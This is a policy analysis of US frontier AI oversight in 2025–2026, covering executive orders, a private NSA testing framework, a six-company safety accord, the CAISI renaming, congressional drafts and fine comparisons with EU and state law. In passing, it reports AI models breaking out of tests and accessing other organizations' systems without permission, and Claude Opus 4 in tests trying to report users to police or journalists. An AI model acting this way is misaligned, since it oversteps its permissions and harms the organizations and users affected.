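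### The two orders compared

The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Executive Order 14409 resemble those in Biden's Executive Order 14110. The two orders' provisions on frontier models have less in common.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Companies had to report, under the Defense Production Act; no official could stop a release | Companies may take part; the section authorizes no licensing or approval before release |
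| Who is covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 on mainly biological data; very large computing clusters | Models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce could replace the initial thresholds | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures, details of who holds the weights, red-team results | Access to the model itself, for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it |
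| Which risks count | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evading human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| What is public | The definition and thresholds, but not the companies' reports | Neither the tests nor the threshold |

Trump's 2026 order has less legal force than Biden's 2023 order and covers a much narrower range of dangers, but it could let officials run their own tests on a model before anyone outside the company has used it. Companies that complied with Biden's order sent the government their own accounts of their tests. The Congressional Research Service says participants may also face closer questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming, which would cover some of what Biden's order had required companies to report.

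The White House has dropped Biden's computing-power threshold, moving further from it than any of the states did. The NSA's tests should measure the danger more directly than computing power did, but they can be run only once a model exists.

A disadvantage of the new test is that nobody outside a small group can check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It also objects that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to a bank or a software company, so officials could use it to reward favorites.

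The federation proposed that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards independently. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would use up time in a 30-day review, but the federation thought this manageable because the centers already work for the Pentagon under contract.

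The Congressional Research Service also cautioned that major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

A voluntary program can still put pressure on companies. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as having "mandatory implications". By July, according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Earlier in the year, Gizmodo reports, it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. Given these actions, a developer deciding whether to volunteer might reasonably consider how officials would treat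 it if it refused.

### A testing framework that stayed private

On 3 August, two days after the order's deadline, a White House official confirmed that the testing framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the White House went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Nolan also found that smaller AI developers were unhappy with the secrecy.

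The administration did not plan to publish the document. Only a select group of companies would know the details, Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous cyber skills might help attackers. Those reasons don't apply to procedural matters such as how long reviews last, who sees the results and how a company becomes a trusted partner. Biden's Commerce Department published its proposed reporting rule and invited comments, so anyone can still read what it would have asked developers to report and who objected. No such record exists for the 2026 framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fills the gaps in the order or how many developers have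 used it.

### Six companies sign an accord

By September, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken out of tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed other organizations' systems without permission, and notes that Meta and OpenAI also reported incidents. Some technology leaders had begun to call for slower development.

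On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where he and the heads of six companies signed a short accord. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed. Microsoft had signed a testing agreement in May but did not sign the accord.

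Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the terms. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems
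- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The arrangement resembles how large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee. The participating companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that eventually "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

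Companies were already doing some of this, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The outside auditor is the most demanding part of the accord. Google DeepMind and xAI had promised only limited outside involvement in their safety frameworks, and Illinois will not require independent audits until 2028. If all six companies keep this promise, the accord will have made outside audits happen sooner and more widely, after legislators in California and New York gave up on requiring them.

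In other ways the companies promised less than they had in Seoul in 2024. They set no thresholds for intolerable risk, did not commit to withholding a model that exceeded such thresholds, and made no new promise to publish anything. The accord also does not require them to report to the government. It shares one element with the template, the assessment of severe risks, but lets each company keep the results private.

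Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. Earlier that day he had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails.

Reactions depended largely on whether people saw the accord as a first step or the whole policy. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Rugaber and colleagues quoted Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia distrusted self-policing because the consequences of incidents would grow as models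 improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

Pascal's criticism is stronger than it would have been a year earlier. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause because it could not rely on competitors to pause too. The accord brought those competitors together, but none of them promised to wait for the others.

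### CAISI becomes CAISSI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By the next day, NIST had adopted the new term on its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Like the 2025 renaming, the new name alone does not depart from the template.

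The center's loss of independence is more serious. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center.

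In November the Associated Press confirmed part of this account. Its story, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), reported that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The version published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the center as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Fall had been its new director six months earlier.

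A practical argument for the change was that somebody had to bring the agencies together. The June order had divided the work among the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, with NIST in a consulting role, and a White House official told The Information about problems with coordination.

But a testing body is useful partly because people outside the government can trust its results. Kratsios was also responsible for promoting American AI, and his office now had informal influence over staff who might find an American model dangerous. While CAISI was publishing, readers could at least examine its methods, as they could with its DeepSeek reports. The government still has a body that tests models, so it has kept that element of the template, but it is now much harder to know how well the body does its job.

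### The drafts in Congress

Trump's successor could revoke Executive Order 14409 as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. A statute would last longer, and members of Congress were drafting several in 2026.

The June House draft reuses more of the template than anything the White House did that year. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, provides for audits, and would give CAISI the legal basis it has never had. The Congressional Research Service calls it the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 and lists transparency, assessment frameworks and security testing among the draft's subjects. The draft would also override state laws for three years.

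Its compute threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as Biden's, but by June 2026 California was already enforcing a law that used that number, and New York had adopted it in its amended RAISE Act. If a federal law used the same threshold, developers would not have to work out again whether they were covered. That is a plausible advantage of keeping 10^26, though it would come from the state laws that a Republican Congress was overriding.

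The preemption clause would work against lock-in to the state laws because developers could follow one set of federal rules instead of three sets of state rules. But the clause would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. If it expired, the states could regulate again, so companies could not safely dismantle everything they had built to comply with state law.

The Senate draft of September departs further from Biden's approach. It includes a duty of care and a power for the government to block models, neither of which was in Biden's order. The duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, would let courts judge whether a developer had been careful enough, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. The power to block models would come closer to the European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw them. It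 would also create the kind of control that Trump had twice disclaimed, in the draft he withdrew and in the order he signed.

House members made further plans in November, but as of early December Congress appears to have passed no law on frontier models. The June text was a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before deciding what to introduce, and the Senate text was still a draft too. Such drafts are good evidence of which ideas legislators consider respectable, but weak evidence of what they will enact. In California and New York, provisions like the power to block in the Senate draft were the first to be removed.

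Some members of Congress had already proposed mandatory testing. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. The Service asks Congress to consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require testing by law. The June order left that choice as it had been under Biden.

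### Events and existing institutions

Mythos explains the timing of the June order well. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traced the voluntary framework to fears that models like Mythos could threaten national security and the economy. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the Treasury may have received the clearinghouse, an unusual responsibility for a finance ministry, because Bessent had become influential in AI policy since Mythos appeared. The order's narrow scope also fits this explanation. It omits biological weapons, which the Action Plan had named a year earlier, and officials working from a general theory of catastrophic risk would be very unlikely to leave them out.

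The accord followed events even more closely. Its clause on models that break into other systems describes what had just happened at three of the companies that signed it. Basu presented the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. Domestic politics probably also contributed. Rugaber and colleagues described the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and Bannon's letter had shown Trump that some of his own supporters wanted stricter rules.

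Existing institutions better explain the May agreements. CAISI signed them within five weeks of the Mythos announcement, using arrangements it had developed with Anthropic and OpenAI over nearly two years. A new office would first have had to hire testers, win the companies' trust and settle how to protect their secrets. If the negotiations began before April, which is quite possible, Mythos had even less to do with the agreements.

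It is harder to say how much the institutions shaped the June order. CAISI had been testing models for OpenAI throughout 2025 and had just signed up three more developers, so Ropes & Gray was wrong to call the signed order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the withdrawn draft would have extended CAISI's agreements, mostly by "bolting on a coordination function", but they understate what was new. The signed order inherited the practice of voluntary access before release and little else. It never mentions CAISI, gives the decisive role to the NSA, creates a classified threshold and adds a stage for trusted partners.

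This is hard to reconcile with lock-in. In 2026 officials had a well-known compute threshold available and did not use it. They also had a testing center with working agreements, but they assigned the central decision to another agency and then brought some of the center's leadership under the White House. If they had found the old arrangement too hard to replace, they would have built on it more.

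Keeping CAISI open in 2025 still mattered for testing related to biological and chemical weapons. Had the administration closed it then, Mythos would probably have led to much the same cyber order, with the NSA in charge. But no incident in 2026 prompted a similar order on biological and chemical weapons, and the June order does not cover them. CAISI's agreements are the main reason the federal government could still test models for those dangers before release.

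## What it costs to depart from the template

The timing of a switching cost matters as well as its size, because a fine that began in 2026 can't explain a decision made in 2025.

Departing from the template can have four switching costs. The legal cost is any fines or court orders that follow when an actor drops something the law requires. The coordination cost is the extra work that departing creates. A developer that invents its own approach has to explain it to each regulator, and a state that writes its own definitions makes companies run a separate compliance system. The information cost is what a government stops learning about frontier models. The reputation cost is the trust an actor loses among customers, employees, voters or other governments.

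Only the legal cost comes with published figures.

### The maximum fines

The state figures below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act amendment (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European figures come from the European Commission's *Article 101*, and the European dates come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

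| Law | Maximum fine for a large developer | When the fine can apply to a missing framework |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | From 1 January 2028 |
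| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Since 2 August 2026, for duties that began on 2 August 2025 |

In all three states only the attorney general can seek these fines, and the grounds are almost identical. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. In Illinois, it is also liable if it fails to hire an auditor. From January 2027, New York and Illinois can also charge a developer $1,000 a day if it has not filed a statement of its owners and contact details.

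In Europe the Commission can fine a developer for breaking the AI Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. It must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must take account of any promises the developer made under the code of practice. The 3% figure exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, so it is the relevant figure for nearly every company defined as large under the state laws.

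### One developer at four dates

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion trains models above both the European and the American compute thresholds. It sells them in the EU and in all three states, and they are recent enough for every duty to apply in full. It has published a safety framework and is considering withdrawing it, along with the risk assessments it describes. The table assumes one first violation in each place.

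| Date | Duties in force | Adopted, but not yet in effect | Maximum fine | Where most of it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | None specific to frontier models | EU duties, due in August 2025 | $0 | Nowhere |
| September 2025 | EU duties to assess and reduce severe risks and to report incidents | EU fines, due in August 2026; SB 53, once Newsom signed it on 29 September | $0 | Nowhere |
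| February 2026 | The same EU duties; SB 53's duty to publish and follow a framework | EU fines; the RAISE Act | $1 million | California |
| February 2027 | EU duties; SB 53; the RAISE Act; in Illinois, incident reports and the ownership statement | Illinois's framework duty, due in January 2028 | $602 million | The EU |

The last figure is $600 million from the EU (3% of the developer's $20 billion annual revenue) plus $1 million each from California and New York, so the EU accounts for 99.7% of it. The developer takes in $1 million every 26 minutes and $600 million every 11 days. New York's higher penalty for repeat violations makes little difference, since the state would have to prove about 200 of them to match one EU fine.

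The AI Act's duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine developers for breaching them. The developer would have broken the Act by abandoning its risk assessments in September 2025, but it could have resumed complying before August 2026 at fairly little risk.

The total also depends on what the developer withdraws. Under the EU's code, a developer gives the AI Office its full framework but publishes only summaries, and only where necessary. A company that took the document off its website but kept following it would therefore risk little in Europe. Its exposure in February 2027 would be about $2 million, all from California and New York. A company that stopped assessing its models would risk the full $602 million, nearly all of it from the EU, even if the document stayed online.

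A developer faces even fewer consequences for weakening its framework. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework at any time and sets no standard for how strict it must be, so a company could replace a demanding framework with a vague one without owing California a penalty. It may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes what it removed and why.

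These are maximum fines, and the likely ones are smaller. European fines must be proportionate, and as of early December 2026 the Commission appears not to have fined any model developer under the Act. But the EU would still be the largest source of legal cost even if the chance of a European fine were fairly low. If both states were certain to impose their full $2 million, the expected European fine would still be higher as long as the chance of the maximum European fine was above 1 in 300.

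### Coordination and reputation

Departing from the template would create extra coordination work for a developer, though the burden seems modest. California, New York and Illinois list the same ten topics that a framework must cover, in the same order and in nearly the same words, so one document can serve all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as following "the same structural template" as the others. A developer that abandoned the shared format would have to show each regulator separately how it managed the same risks.

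The Commerce Department estimated that its unfinished reporting rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, so at $200 an hour this sort of paperwork would cost each company roughly $67,000. Even several reporting systems of that size would be a trivial expense for a developer with $20 billion in turnover. The cost would be much higher if different rules made the developer repeat its tests on different models.

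For states, the coordination problems caused by departing from the template are more likely to grow. If only California changed its compute threshold, developers would have to work with two definitions, because New York and Illinois have both written 10^26 into their statutes. However, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when it recommends changes, to align with any definition in federal law that fits SB 53's purposes, so an act of Congress could move California to a different number.

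Unlike California and New York, Illinois accepts a federal substitute for its incident reports only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. A federal reporting law without audits could therefore free developers from filing state incident reports in California and New York but not in Illinois.

Damage to reputation is the hardest consequence to measure. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists the loss of users' goodwill as a possible result of breaking SB 53, but doesn't quantify it. xAI faced only criticism when it was late with its framework in 2025.

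A company can also lose trust by being open. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic disclosed that in tests that encouraged the model to take initiative, it often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. Anthropic was criticized for this, but later tests found similar behavior in several other leading models, whose developers had avoided the criticism by saying nothing.

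A developer that withdrew its whole framework would attract attention, but one that kept the document and disclosed fewer unfavorable findings might look safer than its competitors. Reputation therefore does much more to keep developers publishing frameworks than to keep them disclosing such findings, which weakens the reputational case for lock-in.

### What Washington lost by leaving

The federal government faced no legal penalty for revoking Executive Order 14110, since nobody could fine Trump for doing so. Any other harm came later, and some of it is hard to trace to the revocation.

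The clearest consequence of departing from the template is lost reporting. In November 2025, Egan and colleagues wrote that the government relied largely on companies to volunteer information and early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely provided both. Google and xAI were harder to judge, because the documents they released with Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 didn't mention sharing information with the government. xAI had signed a memorandum with the Biden administration, but it was unclear how much information the company had shared under that agreement.

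That silence doesn't prove that xAI withheld anything. But xAI had trained Grok-3, the only model known to be above the federal threshold in May 2025, so the reporting rule would have applied to the company whose cooperation was in doubt. When mandatory reporting ended, officials lost little information about Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had testing agreements, but more about companies less willing to volunteer it.

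Voluntary sharing may also become less reliable. Egan and colleagues report that lawyers advised one frontier developer not to work with the government to assess chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, because doing so might expose it to liability or regulation. A mandatory reporting duty would have reduced this problem, because companies couldn't gain an advantage over their rivals by staying silent.

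State laws replace some of the information the federal government gave up, since officials in all three states may share incident reports with it. But they don't have to, and incident reports don't give advance notice of a company's training plans.

The evidence on lost expertise is mixed. The institute lost its first director and, according to a former Biden adviser, the administration hired none of the experts it later needed. But the March 2025 dismissals spared NIST's technical staff, and the institute's appropriation did not fall. The revocation probably made it harder to attract people, though nobody seems to have published the staff figures needed to confirm this.

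It is also hard to show that Washington responded more slowly in 2026 than it would have under Biden's order. Officials finished the testing framework about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, whereas the Biden administration took more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule. The stronger complaint is that the rule would have required companies to report large training runs in advance, so officials would have had formal notice of Mythos well before April if it was above the threshold. Anthropic's agreement with CAISI may have given them informal notice anyway.

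There is better evidence that keeping the institute made the return easier. In 2023 the Commerce Department started with a new office, and it reached testing agreements with two developers ten months after Biden signed his order. In 2026 CAISI signed up three more within five weeks of the Mythos announcement. It had a standard agreement to offer them and a record of useful work. According to Egan and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that CAISI and its British counterpart helped them find weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaking.

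The comparison makes CAISI look somewhat better than it should, because the talks may have begun before Mythos and because by 2026 developers had stronger reasons to cooperate with an administration that had shown it was willing to punish one of them. Still, keeping the institute open from January 2025 to May 2026 cost roughly $13 million in appropriations, a low price for being able to expand testing in weeks instead of most of a year.

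The retreat also weakened the US role in international coordination. Egan and colleagues argue that other governments set the rules when the United States doesn't, and point to the American companies that signed the EU's code and to the World AI Cooperation Organization that China announced in July 2025. They were arguing for a stronger federal role, and China might have founded its organization whatever Trump did. Their point about the code is more persuasive, because most large American developers now follow detailed European guidance on frontier risks and the US government has no comparable public document.

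### What actors did when they were free to leave

The best available test is to look at what actors did while no law bound them. Maximum fines show only what departure could cost, and official statements show only what actors want others to believe about their motives.

Developers faced no fines between the revocation of Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 and the start of the EU's duties on 2 August. All seven large American developers kept or published a framework in that time, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs. Fines therefore can't explain why the frameworks survived.

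The test is weakened by the fact that EU lawmakers had passed the AI Act in 2024, so every large developer knew that binding duties were coming. A company that privately wanted to drop its framework might have kept it for six months to avoid writing another. In that case, the EU duties would have influenced its behavior before they took effect.

CAISI's testing of developers' models is the best example of a practice that no law was about to require. No statute has ever obliged a developer to give CAISI access, yet Anthropic and OpenAI kept providing it under a president who had revoked the order behind the program. Their cooperation in 2025 is better evidence of free choice than the agreements of May 2026, which came after the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

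SB 53 did not require Anthropic's general promise to pause, so the company could drop it in February 2026, but a similar commitment in the EU's code still applied. OpenAI likewise stopped covering manipulation when it was free to and resumed once the code required it. These two cases are the best evidence that legal obligations affect what companies do, and in both, European law made the difference.

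The federal government was free to choose its policy throughout. Trump's officials could have closed the institute before Mythos or restored mandatory reporting after it, but they did neither. They consistently wanted to test models without placing duties on developers.

State legislators were just as free to depart from the template, since nobody could penalize a state for having no frontier law. New York and Illinois went ahead with frontier laws despite Trump's threats.

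### Does a fine count as lock-in?

One could object that these fines are not evidence of lock-in, because a penalty in a new law shows only that legislators decided to require something, not that anyone is stuck with an old arrangement.

The history of the state fines supports this objection. SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model, with a maximum of 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. On a $100 million model, about the cheapest that bill covered, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million. New York's original RAISE Act set the same sums, and Morrison Foerster notes that the amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million. SB 53's maximum was also cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Legislators made these 90% cuts in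 a few months of bargaining, so their earlier choices had not locked them in.

Governor Pritzker presented the Illinois law in the same way. Before signing it, he argued that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests". He concluded that "Illinois has chosen our path," according to the Daily Herald.

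The objection holds for legislators but less well for companies. If a developer would rather drop its framework and keeps it only to avoid a fine, the fine is a switching cost for that developer, however freely legislators chose it. A law can therefore lock in the companies it covers without locking in the lawmakers. The template itself is locked in if lawmakers would keep these laws even after they stopped agreeing with them, but the laws are too new to tell whether that is so.

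The laws do suggest how lock-in might develop. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. New York's legislators repeated the finding almost word for word. Because companies already had the documents, legislators could require them without adding much burden for anyone. The requirement then made the documents harder to drop. The sequence began with decisions that companies made in 2023 and 2024, and those decisions became much harder to reverse only in August 2026, eighteen months after the revocation.
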